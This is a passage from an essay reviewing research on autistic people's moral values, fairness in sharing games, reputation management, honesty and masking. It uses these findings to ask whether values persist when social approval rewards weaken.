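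Dempsey (2022), in *The Development of Morality in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, describes earlier interviews with six autistic adults about moral situations. All five foundations came up, with care and fairness the most prominent. The interviewees were mostly left-wing and there was no comparison group, so their answers may reflect their politics rather than their autism. The interviews are more useful for showing what a low score on authority might mean. One interviewee said, "I don't hold respect for people just because they're an authority figure", and added that authority figures have to show respect too. Another thought that people in authority have special moral responsibilities. Both care how authority works, and think that people in charge have to earn respect or live up to their position.

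### Interest in status

Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz (2023), in *Why Autistic Sociality is Different*, propose that autistic people are less interested in competing for social status. They call this the reduced status-seeking hypothesis, which covers not noticing status, not wanting it and distrusting hierarchies. On their account, many autistic people prefer to deal with others as equals and object when powerful people get special treatment.

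*Autism, Social Reward and the Robustness of Human Values* reports finding no research that directly tested which moral values autistic people hold. Its evidence is mostly what autistic people have written in memoirs, advice books, online forums and social media. In *A Field Guide to Earthlings*, Star Ford advises autistic readers who are confused by other people's use of the word "friend" to replace it with "strategic ally". In the memoir *Pretending to Be Normal*, Liane Holliday Willey recalls being thrilled when some popular girls at school invited her to the shopping mall. When they arrived, the girls got out of her car and told her what time to come back and drive them home.

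These accounts are a good source of hypotheses, but they can't show how common the attitude is. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz deliberately chose well-known writers, and autistic people who enjoy office politics have little reason to post about finding it baffling. Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz acknowledge that workers on general forums also complain about hierarchy and pointless rules, and that some autistic people want to join the army. Willey's story is about someone who very much wanted the popular girls to like her. People at the bottom of a hierarchy have good reason to dislike it even if they would be happy at the top.

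In one set of interviews that Caldwell-Harris and Schwartz describe, many autistic teenagers said they didn't want to be "cool". Some preferred to be true to themselves, while others said they didn't understand the rules for being cool. In another study, autistic children were much less likely than other children to go along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. But autistic adults changed their answers on a memory test to match other people's as often as non-autistic adults did. This might mean that autistic people will follow a group when it could be right, but care less about fitting in when it is plainly wrong. *Listening to autistic voices regarding competing for social status*, a letter in the journal *Autism*, again bases its case for the hypothesis on autistic people's writings, and ends by calling for systematic studies.

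### Values that persist and values that weaken

In the adult studies, autistic people value care as much as others do, and fairness as much or slightly more. The only values they sometimes hold less strongly are loyalty, authority and purity. So some human values may survive a change in reward better than others. Someone could keep their compassion and sense of fairness while losing some of their attachment to group and rank.

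The loss is small enough to leave autistic people's values well within the human range, since millions of non-autistic liberals also put care and fairness far above the binding values. Weaker loyalty also need not mean caring less about the people one is close to. *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults* found that autistic participants were more generous than others to socially distant people and no less generous to those close to them.

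Byrnes's theory offers one explanation for why some values would weaken while others persist. A person with typical Sympathy Reward and weak Approval Reward might care about others as much as anyone, but see less point in deference and convention. But weak Approval Reward doesn't explain why autistic children condemned harmless breaches of convention more strongly than other children did, or why many autistic people fear disapproval enough to have social anxiety.

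If this explanation is right, care persists in autistic people because the reward behind it never weakened, so its persistence would not be evidence that care is robust. Some of Greenberg and colleagues' data fit this explanation. A subset of their participants, including 85 autistic people, also completed an empathy questionnaire. The autistic participants scored lower than the others on cognitive empathy, but not significantly lower on affective empathy, the kind closer to Sympathy Reward. In both groups, people with less affective empathy tended to give care less weight (*r* = 0.29 in autistic participants and 0.39 in the others). These correlations are modest and based on self-reports, but we would not expect them if care were independent of how strongly people respond to other people's feelings.

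## Do autistic people share fairly?

People can say on a questionnaire that fairness matters without giving anything up. To find out whether they will give something up for it, researchers ask them to divide money, or stickers if they are children, with someone else.

### How sharing games work

In the dictator game, one player receives a sum of money and decides how much to give to another player, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the other player can reject the offer, and then neither gets anything. Hartley and Fisher (2018) note in *Do Children with Autism Spectrum Disorder Share Fairly and Reciprocally?* that typical adults give away 20–25% of the money in the dictator game but offer 40–45% in the ultimatum game.

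Strategy explains part of that gap. A player who would like to keep $8 out of $10 may offer $5 because she expects the other player to turn down $2. The dictator game is therefore a better test of whether someone wants to share. A player who turns down $2 gives up that money to stop the other player getting $8. Accepting it wouldn't be unfair to anyone, but people might refuse because they object to unfairness or because they hate getting less than the other player.

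The norm of splitting equally is so strong that the dictator game reveals little about people who would happily keep less than half. Fewer than 5% of people give away more than half the money, according to *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*.

Social discounting means that people are less generous to those they are less close to. Researchers measure it by repeating a sharing task with recipients ranging from a best friend to a stranger.

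### Friends, acquaintances and strangers

For *Increased prosocial value orientation in autistic adults* (2025), Paul Forbes and colleagues measured social discounting in 37 autistic and 38 non-autistic adults in London. Participants named the person they felt closest to (social distance 1) and people at distances 5, 10 and 20. They had to leave out anyone they disliked. They also had to leave out anyone who shared their home or bank account, because giving money to that person can be much like keeping it. Distance 50 was someone they had met but whose name they couldn't remember, and distance 100 was a complete stranger.

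For each recipient, participants set six sliders, each with nine ways of dividing money between themselves and the other person. Forbes and colleagues turned the six answers into a single number, the social value orientation angle. Take someone who keeps an average of 83 and gives an average of 73:

1. Subtract 50 from each average, which leaves 33 for the participant and 23 for the other person.
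2. Divide the other person's figure by the participant's: 23 / 33 = 0.697.
3. Take the inverse tangent of 0.697, which is about 35 degrees.

A larger angle means more generosity. At 0 degrees the other person gets an average of 50, and at 45 degrees both people average the same amount. Angles from about 22 to 57 degrees count as prosocial, and those from about −12 to 22 degrees count as individualistic.

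The table gives each group's average angle. A positive *d* means the autistic group was more generous, and the asterisk marks the only difference that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Recipient (social distance) | Non-autistic | Autistic | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest person (1) | 40.5° | 39.6° | −0.06 |
| Named person (5) | 30.6° | 35.7° | 0.36 |
| Named person (10) | 26.7° | 31.9° | 0.32 |
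| Named person (20) | 21.3° | 28.2° | 0.46 |
| Someone barely known (50) | 7.8° | 20.4° | 0.78* |
| Complete stranger (100) | 6.0° | 15.3° | 0.52 |

Both groups were about equally generous to the person closest to them. They differed most in how generous they were to someone they barely knew. A participant who kept an average of 85 would give that person about 63 at an angle of 20.4 degrees, and about 55 at 7.8 degrees.

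The autistic group was also more generous to complete strangers, but this difference was not significant after the correction. Making six comparisons raises the odds that one will look significant by chance, so Forbes and colleagues multiplied each *p*-value by six, which raised the one for strangers from 0.027 to 0.16. This is a strict correction, and the planned test of the whole pattern was significant (*p* = 0.032). From one recipient to the next, the angle fell by about 4.9 degrees in the autistic group and 7.0 degrees in the other group. Autistic adults are therefore quite likely to be more generous to strangers too, though this experiment can't confirm it. It also can't establish that the groups treat their closest friends identically, because with samples this small, the true difference could be nearly half a standard deviation in either direction.

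#### Were autistic participants just repeating themselves?

Earlier experiments had found the same pattern, but one of the options in them was always the same equal split. Since insistence on sameness is part of autism, autistic participants might have kept choosing that option because it was familiar.

Repetition doesn't explain the result. Forbes and colleagues made all six sliders different so that someone who always chose the option on the far left would divide the money differently each time. They also counted how many different angles each participant had across the six recipients. The average was 4.5 in the autistic group and 4.7 in the other group, and three people in each group had the same angle for everyone.

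The stakes were low, however. The 75 participants made 36 choices each, and a computer picked only 12 of all those choices to pay out, so any one choice had less than a 1 in 200 chance of costing anybody money. The odds were the same for both groups, but people might share differently if they expected to pay every time. The participants also had average IQs above 100, and no study of social discounting in autism has included people with high support needs or people who don't speak.

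### The German and Japanese experiments

*Autistic adults tend to be more generous towards strangers, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that Forbes also led, in Germany, with 28 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults. Participants chose between €75 each for themselves and another person, or a larger amount for themselves and nothing for the other person. Someone who turned down €115 to split equally gave up €40. As in London, generosity fell with social distance in both groups, but much less in the autistic group.

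The German team also changed how they described the choice. In one version, the other person already had €75 and would lose it if the participant took the larger sum. The outcomes were the same, but non-autistic participants were much more generous when the selfish choice was described as causing a loss. The wording made very little difference to autistic participants.

Tei and colleagues (2019) had already found shallower social discounting in autistic adults in Japan. They also tested visual perspective-taking. Autistic participants whose own viewpoint interfered more when they judged what someone else could see tended to be more generous, so this kind of egocentrism doesn't seem to make people selfish.

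The experiments in three countries had similar results, and because Tei's team was separate from Forbes's, the finding doesn't depend on one laboratory. All the experiments were small, though. In Germany, 76% of the non-autistic participants had a university degree, compared with 32% of the autistic participants.

### Less generous to friends and charities

By contrast, Warnell and colleagues (2019) found that autistic adolescents and young adults in America were less generous than other participants to people close to them. The autistic participants were also less willing to wait for a larger payment, so they may have found it harder in general to pass up money they could have now. But people who discounted the future more steeply didn't reliably discount other people more steeply.

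Autistic adults also gave less to charity than non-autistic adults in an experiment by Lin, Tsai and colleagues (2012), *Reduced social preferences in autism*. The researchers showed 16 autistic and 16 non-autistic adults 50 charities, one at a time. For each charity, participants decided how much of $60 to donate. They kept 20% of whatever was left, so giving $10 cost them only $2. Donations were anonymous, and the researchers carried out one randomly chosen decision with real money.

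Autistic participants gave an average of $8.69 to charities that help people, such as the American Red Cross, while non-autistic participants gave $21.82. Across all 50 charities, the averages were $10.01 and $17.97, a difference that was not statistically significant. Autistic participants gave a smaller share of their donations to charities that help people, but they gave more than non-autistic participants to some mental health charities, particularly those focused on autism.

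Lin and colleagues suggest that autistic people put less value on helping others. Their data also fit a narrower explanation, that autistic people are less swayed by the way charities for people present themselves. The two groups gave similar ratings of how much each charity would help, but the autistic group found the pictures and descriptions of charities for people less persuasive. A charity's photograph of a sad child is meant to move viewers, but someone it doesn't move may still help a person in front of them. Participants who reported more empathic concern did not give noticeably more to these charities, though a study of 32 people could easily miss such a link.

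The largest study of children also found less sharing, but the result depends heavily on which statistic is used. In *Empathy, Theory of Mind, and Prosocial Behaviors in Autistic Children* (Wang, Auyeung and colleagues, 2022), 96 autistic and 167 typically developing children in China played the dictator game with stickers. Each child decided alone in a room, and the recipient was an anonymous child of the same age and gender. 63.5% of the autistic children shared at least one sticker, compared with 79.6% of the typically developing children. However, the average number shared was almost the same, at 1.7 for the autistic children and 1.8 for the others.

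After adjusting for other differences between the groups, Wang and colleagues estimated that autistic children shared 0.78 fewer stickers than non-autistic children. They adjusted for autistic trait scores, among other things, so the estimate in effect compares autistic children with non-autistic children who have equally strong autistic traits, and few such children exist. The unadjusted figures have problems too, because the autistic children had lower IQs and came from poorer families.

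Autistic children who passed the theory-of-mind tests shared about one sticker more than those who did not. Affective empathy was not linked to sharing in the game, although parents described the more empathic children as more helpful in daily life. A child who doesn't realize that an absent stranger would like some stickers may keep them all without being selfish.

### Children who accept bad offers

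Hartley and Fisher had 15 autistic children play both games with a puppet. The autistic children were about nine years old on average but had the vocabulary of a typical five-year-old, so the researchers compared them with 18 typically developing children who were mostly about four. The children and the puppet took turns dividing eight stickers.

The autistic children and the other children both offered an average of about 2.8 stickers in the dictator game and 3.3 or 3.4 in the ultimatum game. Both groups mentioned fairness about equally often when they explained their offers, as in "He gave half, I give half". Nine of the autistic children's 30 explanations were about pleasing the puppet, as in "Make him happy with that many", compared with five of the other children's 34.

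The groups differed in how they reacted to the puppet's offers. When it offered only one sticker out of eight, autistic children accepted 40% of the time and the other children 11%, a difference that just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.054). Autistic children were also less likely to reciprocate. After a fair offer in the ultimatum game, they made a fair offer back 56% of the time, compared with 93% for the other children. After an unfair offer, they gave the puppet more than half the stickers in a third of cases, which the other children never did.

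Hartley and Fisher treat two very different behaviours as failures to reciprocate. Keeping most of the stickers after the puppet has shared equally is less fair than what most children do, whereas giving a stingy puppet extra stickers is forgiving, or perhaps a sign that the child was ignoring what the puppet had done. These percentages also come from only a dozen or so turns of each kind.

Hartley and Fisher describe an earlier experiment by Sally and Hill in which many autistic children, especially those who failed a false-belief test, offered zero or one point out of ten in the ultimatum game. The same group made ordinary offers in the dictator game, where the other player can't refuse. Greedy children should have given least in that game, so the low ultimatum offers are better explained by difficulty in predicting that the other player would reject them.

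#### Equal shares or more for everyone?

In another experiment, 57 autistic and 69 non-autistic children aged 9 to 15 repeatedly chose whether they and another player would get one coin each or some other amounts. The Transmitter's *Children with autism heed fairness, but put themselves first* reports that both groups usually avoided options that left the other player with nothing. But the autistic children more often took two coins and gave the other player one.

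The headline is a bit unfair, because the other player got one coin whether the child took one or two. Hartley and Fisher add that autistic children in this experiment also more often chose to take one coin and give the other player two, which they would have had no reason to do if they were simply putting themselves first. They seem to have cared less about equal shares, and perhaps more about the total number of coins. This fits the lower envy among autistic adults in Loustau and colleagues' online sample, since people who seldom compare themselves with others have less reason to mind an unequal split.

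Results from the ultimatum game are less consistent. In *Highly logical and non-emotional decisions in both risky and social contexts*, Molins, Ben-Hassen Jemni and colleagues (2024) gave 27 autistic and 25 non-autistic adults 45 offers each for splitting €20. The autistic adults accepted about 21 offers on average and the non-autistic adults about 14, although individuals varied widely in both groups. But in *Understanding decision-making in autistic children and adolescents*, Ghosn, Perea and colleagues (2025) found no statistically significant difference among 48 people aged 8 to 18, with autistic participants accepting 8% of unfair offers and non-autistic participants 17%. They also cite one study in which autistic adolescents accepted fewer unfair offers than their non-autistic peers, and several in which autistic children and adolescents accepted more.

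In Ghosn and colleagues' dictator game, autistic participants were less selfish than the comparison group. They approved 42% of splits that gave them the larger share, such as 16 for themselves and 4 for the other person, while the comparison group approved 69%. Autistic participants also took longer to respond to offers that favoured them. But when asked how much of €100 they would give away, the groups gave similar answers of about €40 and €34. The other player was imaginary, so participants gave up no real money in either task.

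### Why might autistic adults give more to people they barely know?

#### Age

Age might explain why Warnell's younger participants behaved differently from the adults in the other social discounting experiments. In Lin and Zhang's *Age Difference in Social Discounting* (2020), older adults were more generous than younger ones to people they weren't close to. But age can't explain the difference between the groups in London, where the autistic participants were about five years younger on average. And Ghosn and colleagues found less selfishness in autistic children and teenagers.

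#### A rule of equal shares

Forbes and colleagues think autistic people apply norms of fairness more consistently. A person who believes in splitting things equally has no reason to change the split because the other person is a stranger or because the same choice is worded as a loss. This would explain why the wording hardly affected the autistic participants in Germany.

If autistic people are generous mainly when a rule specifies how much to give, that would also explain some of the contrary results. Warnell's participants chose between a smaller sum for themselves and a larger sum for someone else, so they couldn't split the money equally. There is no obvious fair share for the Red Cross either. Autistic people's generosity should therefore stand out in the German task but not in these.

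However, the average angle of the autistic group in London fell from about 40 degrees for the closest person to 15 for a stranger, and very few autistic participants treated all six recipients the same. At most, autistic people give the rule somewhat more weight than non-autistic people do. The six sliders also can't distinguish a wish for equal shares from a wish for the largest combined total, and the coin experiment suggests that some autistic children prefer the larger total.

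People can follow a rule themselves without giving up money to enforce it on others, so accepting unfair offers is not necessarily further evidence against the rule. Another result is harder to explain. Molins and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their participants' decisions to estimate what each person regards as a fair offer and how much that standard changes as they see more offers. The autistic adults' standard changed more than other people's, whereas a firm rule should have made it change less.

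If the rule does explain the extra giving, that is some evidence for value robustness, because a person could share with a nameless acquaintance without getting much reward from the acquaintance's company or approval. They might still get Approval Reward from thinking someone they admire would approve.

#### Caring less about money

Autistic people also seemed to respond slightly less to the prospect of money in the brain-imaging studies, so giving it away may be less of a sacrifice for them. But if so, they should also have given more than others to their closest friends and to charity, and they did not. In London, the groups also gave similar answers to a questionnaire about money, including questions about whether it brings power or security.

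Generosity alone doesn't show how strong someone's social reward is. *The role of social motivation in sharing and fairness* found that people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that usually makes people very sociable, also gave more overall in a dictator game.

#### Less favouritism towards friends

In the London results, the gap between what friends and strangers received was smaller in the autistic group because strangers received more, while the closest friends received as much as usual. Autistic people might still favour their friends less, which would fit their slightly lower scores for loyalty. But participants divided money separately with each person, so being generous to a stranger never left a friend with less. A better test of favouritism would make participants choose between a friend and a stranger.

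Autistic people can favour some people over others. In *Autistic and non-autistic prosocial decision-making*, Rush, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked 30 autistic and 30 non-autistic people to make a physical effort to earn rewards for themselves or someone else. Both groups chose to work harder for themselves. Participants chose to make the same effort for autistic and non-autistic people, but autistic participants then used more force when the reward was for another autistic person. Non-autistic participants used about the same force whether or not the other person was autistic. Autistic people may feel closer to a stranger who is also autistic, in which case social distance depends on more than how well two people know each other.

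## Do autistic people behave better when watched?

Someone may give money to a stranger because they want the stranger to have it, or because they want other people to think well of them. Researchers can separate these motives by having the same person make the same choices alone and in front of an observer. If people give to win approval, they should give less when alone, and the difference should be smaller for people who care less about approval.

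A change in behaviour is easier to interpret than no change. Someone who gives more when watched is clearly responding to the observer, but someone who gives the same amount may not care about approval, may not have thought about what the observer thinks, or may get approval from an imagined audience. Byrnes links Approval Reward to pride and self-image, and people can feel proud when they are alone.

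### Giving to charity in front of an observer

The Transmitter's *Peer pressure* describes the best-known of these experiments, run by Izuma and colleagues (2011). They gave $45 each to 10 autistic and 11 non-autistic people, then asked them 50 times for some of the money on behalf of the United Nations Children's Fund. Some requests were a good deal for the charity, such as paying $4 so that it would receive $16. Others were terrible, such as paying $16 so that it would receive $4. Participants had to honour one randomly chosen decision. They answered the requests both alone and while a third person watched and wrote down their choices, supposedly because of a computer error.

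Non-autistic participants accepted more requests when watched, and those who had initially given least changed the most. Autistic participants gave slightly less than the others overall and, if anything, a little less when watched. Both groups responded faster on a simple attention test when watched, so the autistic participants had noticed the observer.

Ralph Adolphs, the principal investigator, said in a Caltech statement that the step of thinking about what others think of us "seems to be completely lacking in individuals with autism". That is far too strong a conclusion to draw from ten people who didn't change their donations, since they might have known what the observer would think and not cared.

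Cage and colleagues tested this possibility in *Reputation management* (2013), with 19 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults. Participants gave money to a charity and to a person, both alone and while observed. For half of them, the observer was also the recipient and could later give some money back. The autistic adults again gave no more to charity when watched. When the observer could repay them, both groups gave the observer more, but the increase was smaller in the autistic group.

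So autistic adults can manage their reputation when there is a reason to. The researchers suggest that they do it less than non-autistic adults because they expect less in return. However, giving more to someone who may pay you back is a sensible way to make money, so the result shows that the autistic participants could think about the observer's opinion of them, but not that they would have enjoyed a good opinion for its own sake. Only about ten people in each group played this version.

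#### Children

In *Reputation Management in Children on the Autism Spectrum*, Cage, Bird and Pellicano (2016) studied 33 autistic and 33 non-autistic children aged 7 to 14. The children divided points with other players in an online game, sometimes while another child sat beside them and wrote down what they gave. Neither group gave more when watched.

The children also played games that ended with a leader board, which the researchers had rigged to put them either first or eighth out of ten. They could choose whether to save their position for others to see, and the autistic and non-autistic children didn't differ in how they managed their reputation this way. Their reasons may have differed, though, because reputation management was related to social motivation in the non-autistic children and to reciprocity in the autistic children. The link with reciprocity fits the adults' greater interest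 in an observer who could repay them.

Autistic children seem less inclined to flatter. Cage and colleagues describe an experiment in which children rated a drawing and then learned that the experimenter had drawn it. Only the non-autistic children raised their ratings. But when autistic children could win a prize by explaining why they deserved it, they described themselves more positively than usual, as other children did.

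#### How large is the usual effect?

Non-autistic people don't always give more when watched either. In *Green when seen?*, a study of the general population, people who could give up to €2 to an environmental organisation gave an average of €0.51 when observed and €0.52 when not. If the usual effect is this unreliable, its absence in a small autistic group doesn't tell us much about that group.

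An average effect of zero could also hide large individual differences. *Audience effects*, a review, notes that social anxiety usually makes people respond more strongly to being watched, and many autistic people have social anxiety. Some autistic people may change their behavior a lot when watched, while others don't change it at all.

### Refusing money from a bad cause

In all these experiments, behaving well meant giving something away. *Right Temporoparietal Junction Underlies Avoidance of Moral Transgression in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Hu, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) added the chance to profit from doing something wrong. Twenty autistic and 28 non-autistic people in Brazil, aged 14 to 25, each made 256 decisions in a brain scanner.

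In half of the decisions, participants could give up between 1 and 8 reais (a real was worth about 20 US cents) so that a children's education charity would receive between 4 and 32. In the other half, they could gain between 1 and 8 reais, but an organisation called No Dogs and Cats would also receive between 4 and 32. The organisation aimed to clean up the streets by exterminating stray animals. If participants refused an offer, no money changed hands. The researchers chose one decision at random and paid it out.

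Before the scan, participants met a person who would watch some of their choices from the control room. A picture of eyes on the screen marked the public decisions and a padlock marked the private ones.

Non-autistic participants behaved slightly better in public. Their odds of making the moral choice (paying the charity or refusing the bad cause) were 1.16 times as high in public as in private. Someone who made the moral choice 60% of the time in private would make it 63% or 64% of the time in public. Autistic participants' odds were slightly lower in public, but the difference wasn't significant.

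The evidence for a difference between the groups is weaker than the main analysis suggests. That analysis allowed for some people being more moral than others, but assumed that everyone in a group responded equally to the observer. This can make a small effect seem more certain than it is. When Hu and colleagues estimated each person's response to the observer and compared the groups, the difference was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.08).

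The groups differed much more in how they treated the bad cause. Autistic participants refused over 85% of its offers, significantly more than non-autistic participants did. The gap was clearest in private and no longer significant in public, where non-autistic participants refused more often than they did in private. If autistic participants had been refusing to look good, we would expect the gap to be larger in public. They accepted about 60% of the charity's offers, which was not significantly different from the other group.

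#### The choice model

To work out why people refused, Hu and colleagues compared eight mathematical models of how they might have weighed each offer. In the model that best fitted the choices, the value of accepting an offer from the bad cause is

*V* = (*α* − *qθ*) × *S* + (*β* − *qθ*) × *O*

*S* is the money the participant would gain and *O* is the money the organisation would gain. The weights *α* and *β* are how much the participant cares about each. *θ* is the effect of being watched, which applies only in public (*q* = 1) and not in private (*q* = 0). Refusing is always worth zero, so the further *V* falls below zero, the more likely the participant is to refuse.

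Suppose Ana has *α* = 2, *β* = −1 and *θ* = 0.5, and can gain 8 reais if No Dogs and Cats gets 4. In private, accepting is worth (2 × 8) − (1 × 4) = 12, so she will probably take the money. In public, it's worth (1.5 × 8) − (1.5 × 4) = 6, so she is less likely to take it. If she would gain only 1 real and the organisation would get 32, accepting in private is worth −30, and she will almost certainly refuse.

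On average, non-autistic participants gave their own gain a weight close to zero (0.9), while autistic participants gave it a weight of −9.3. Taken literally, this means the autistic participants liked an offer *less* when it paid them more, as though taking the money were wrong in itself. They also put a more negative weight on the organisation's gain (−11.5, compared with −4.9). The groups' weights didn't differ significantly for the charity's offers.

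But the model has no term for refusing on principle. A participant who turned down every offer without looking at the amounts would get two strongly negative weights, and so would one who found an offer more repugnant with each extra real. The negative weights may therefore reflect refusal regardless of the amounts.

#### Moral commitment or a rigid rule?

Hu and colleagues suggest that autistic participants followed a rule against serving a bad cause because they took the harm it would do more seriously. They also consider another explanation, that autistic people tend to repeat behaviour and find it hard to adjust. This fits the refusals but not the charity decisions, where the same people accepted some offers and refused others.

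They argue that the autistic participants didn't simply dislike the bad cause more, because both groups rated it about equally low. However, on a scale from 0 to 10, every autistic participant gave it a 0 and the other group averaged 0.3. With ratings already at or near the bottom of the scale, a stronger dislike among the autistic participants might not have shown up.

Refusing to break a rule for any amount of money can be a form of moral commitment. Someone who thinks only about consequences might take 8 reais while the organisation gets 4, then give all 8 to an animal shelter. Most of us would still understand a person who refused the offer, and few people would admire a friend who took money from dog-killers whenever it was enough. In one version of their abstract, Hu and colleagues wrote of a "specific impairment in moral decision-making", which is an odd way to describe turning the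 money down.

A case where keeping the rule does harm would separate the two readings better. Hu and colleagues cite one, in which a man steals medicine for his dying wife because he can't afford it. Autistic people judged the theft less acceptable than others did. This supports the idea that some autistic people hold to moral rules more firmly even when breaking them would help somebody, though they were only judging a story. In the Brazilian experiment, refusing cost only the participant and an organisation that killed animals, so both readings predict the same choice.

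The result also comes from only 19 autistic people, after Hu and colleagues excluded one who had refused every offer from both causes. The study included only one bad cause, and an animal lover would refuse its offers for reasons that might not apply to tax fraud. NeuroClastic's *Autistic people care too much, research says* points out that the study didn't account for socioeconomic status, which matters because even a few reais are harder to turn down when you need the money.

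#### The right temporoparietal junction

In these decisions, the right temporoparietal junction, the theory-of-mind region that helps people excuse accidents, might track what the observer thinks, or it might help register a conflict between money and morality.

Hu and colleagues compared this region's activity patterns between every pair of decisions. If the region distinguishes good causes from bad ones, its patterns should be more alike for two charity offers than for a charity offer and a No Dogs and Cats offer. This was true in both groups, but less clearly in autistic participants. The correlation between brain patterns and type of cause was 0.10 in the autistic group and 0.15 in the comparison group. The groups didn't differ in how well the region distinguished public from private decisions, so this result doesn't support the idea that autistic participants failed to register the audience.

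Research on non-autistic people also connects the region to moral conflict. Obeso, Moisa and colleagues (*A causal role for right temporo-parietal junction in signaling moral conflict*, 2018) used a similar task while interfering with the region from outside the skull. According to Hu and colleagues, this made people less willing to take the bad cause's money when the cause stood to gain a lot, but didn't change how they responded to an observer.

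It's hard to say what the brain result means. The autistic participants' brain activity differed less clearly between good and bad causes, even though their behaviour differed more sharply. Good and bad causes also appeared in separate scanning runs, and brain patterns differ between runs for technical reasons. The refusals are better evidence about values than the scans.

### Speaking up at work

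Wanting approval can also make people behave worse. An employee who notices that her manager is falsifying the accounts may keep quiet because nobody else has said anything and she doesn't want to seem difficult. People are generally less likely to step in when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect.

Dolan's *Autistic employees more likely to speak up about workplace issues, study finds* (2023) describes a study in which Hartman and colleagues (2023) asked 33 autistic and 34 non-autistic employees about seven workplace problems. These ranged from a mistake in a training manual to gross misconduct by a manager, with one to ten other people present. Autistic employees were more likely to say they would speak up and less likely to say that the other people had influenced their decision. But when they would not step in, they were more likely than non-autistic employees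 to say that others had influenced them. York University's *People with autism less likely to succumb to bystander effect* (2023) presents this as greater candour, since non-autistic people were more reluctant to admit such influence.

These are survey answers, and it is much easier to say you would report your manager than to do it. The groups also weren't well matched. *An ethical advantage of autistic employees in the workplace* (Hartman and Hartman, 2024), a follow-up paper with groups of the same size, gives average ages of 36 for the autistic employees and 23 for the others. A 36-year-old may be more willing to challenge a manager for reasons unrelated to autism. The researchers tried to adjust for age and sex, but this is difficult with so few people.

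The follow-up also measured moral disengagement, the habit of excusing bad behaviour to oneself. Participants rated their agreement with statements such as that people can't be blamed for doing something technically wrong when all their friends are doing it too. Autistic employees averaged 1.4 on a five-point scale and the others 1.9. Hartman and Hartman conclude that autistic adults are less likely to behave unethically in general, but they measured only what people agreed with, not how they behaved when they had an opportunity to do something wrong.

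Even if autistic and non-autistic people do differ in the bystander effect, the difference might have little to do with approval. People also stay quiet because they take others' calm as a sign that nothing is wrong, or because they assume someone else will deal with the problem. An autistic employee who pays less attention to her colleagues' faces might speak up even though she cares a lot about what they think of her.

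### Honesty

Many people believe that autistic people can't or won't lie. *Differences in naturalistic deception between autistic and neurotypical individuals* (Bharadwaj, Sweller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 studies of 430 autistic and 430 neurotypical people, and could combine the results of ten. Autistic participants deceived less than neurotypical participants in hide-and-seek games, but not significantly less in tests of resistance to temptation.

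Hide-and-seek games are a poor test of honesty because lying is how you win, and nobody disapproves of it. *Deceptive behaviour in autism* describes games in which a child hides an object in one of three boxes and then has to point to the wrong box to fool an opponent. A child who points to the right box probably hasn't worked out what the opponent will believe. Practice seems to help people deceive. In van Tiel, Deliens and colleagues (2020), *Strategic Deception in Adults with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, autistic adults deceived less at the start of a computer game but learned faster, and ended up deceiving at least as often as non-autistic adults.

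Temptation tests are more revealing. In a typical test, an adult tells a child not to peek at a toy, leaves the room, and later asks whether the child peeked. A child who lies about peeking is protecting herself from disapproval or punishment, and autistic children seem to lie about as often as other children.

Adults' reports are similar. *Autistic adults' inclination to lie in everyday situations* tested the prediction that autistic adults would be less inclined to lie, and found no significant difference. *Exploring lie frequency and emotional experiences of deceptive decision-making in autistic adults* covered lies told for different reasons. The autistic adults said they would be less likely to lie to benefit or protect a group they belonged to, and that they would feel more guilt about lying. That fits their slightly lower scores for loyalty, but a general commitment to honesty should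 have made them less likely to tell other lies too.

### Masking

Many autistic people mask, or camouflage, their autistic traits, which suggests that they care what others think. Khudiakova, Alexandrovsky and colleagues (2025), in *What We Know and Do Not Know About Camouflaging, Impression Management*, regard masking as a form of the impression management that everyone does. Non-autistic people use similar strategies for similar reasons, though using them may take autistic people more effort.

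Masking is hard to reconcile with the claim that autistic people never think about their reputation. People who mask have to predict how others will see them and adjust their behaviour, sometimes for hours at a time. Many autistic people say masking leaves them anxious, depressed or burnt out, although questionnaire studies have had inconsistent results.

Masking is weaker evidence that approval feels good, because some people may do it only to keep a job or avoid bullying. *A systematic review of social camouflaging in autistic adults and youth* found that people mask both to protect themselves and because they want social connection. The second motive is closer to Approval Reward. Khudiakova and colleagues emphasise self-protection and argue that stigma often forces autistic people to mask.

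Autistic people who work hard at their reputation may still ignore an observer when they give to charity because they learned to mask in response to particular problems, such as classmates mocking them for flapping their hands. Classmates rarely mock anyone for giving too little to charity. The observer in an experiment is also a stranger whose opinion has no consequences. The experiments may also have missed the people who mask most, since women are more likely to mask than men and only four of the 20 autistic participants in Brazil were female.

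In Hartman's study, people who masked more were more likely to say they would speak up, whether or not they were autistic. Hartman suggests that people mask at work partly to appear to be responsible employees. If so, some of the autistic employees' willingness to report problems may have come from wanting approval. Autistic employees who masked more also reported being more influenced by the people around them.

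### How far conduct depends on approval

Autistic adults' donations to charity don't seem to depend on whether someone is watching, but non-autistic people's hardly do either. In the Brazilian experiment, an observer changed non-autistic participants' behaviour by only a few percentage points. Most of the good conduct in these experiments would have happened in private, whether or not the participants were autistic. So the non-autistic participants' results are enough to show that good conduct largely doesn't depend on the approval of people in the room.

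Autistic people would be stronger evidence for the argument if they behaved well despite having had very little Approval Reward throughout their lives. Their social anxiety and masking suggest that many have had more than that. People can also still feel pride, or imagine what their mother would say, when no one is watching.

If Byrnes is right that people unlearn desires that no longer bring any reward, something must keep rewarding the participants who turned down No Dogs and Cats in private. That reward could be pride in having refused, or it could be Sympathy Reward, since the offer was to pay them for the deaths of dogs and cats, and a person can find that unbearable without caring who is watching.

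## Are autistic people more sensitive to injustice?

Many autistic people say that injustice upsets them more than it upsets most people, and clinicians often say so too. Refusing money from No Dogs and Cats fits that description. Psychologists use the term justice sensitivity for how readily a person notices injustice and how strongly they react to it. They have a standard questionnaire for measuring it, but they don't seem to have used it to study autistic people. Simply Psychology's overview of the evidence, *Justice Sensitivity in Autism*, reports that no study has given autistic people a validated scale, and there is no sign of one from 2025 or 2026. The evidence comes from interviews, clinical experience and experiments that were mostly about something else.

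### The four viewpoints

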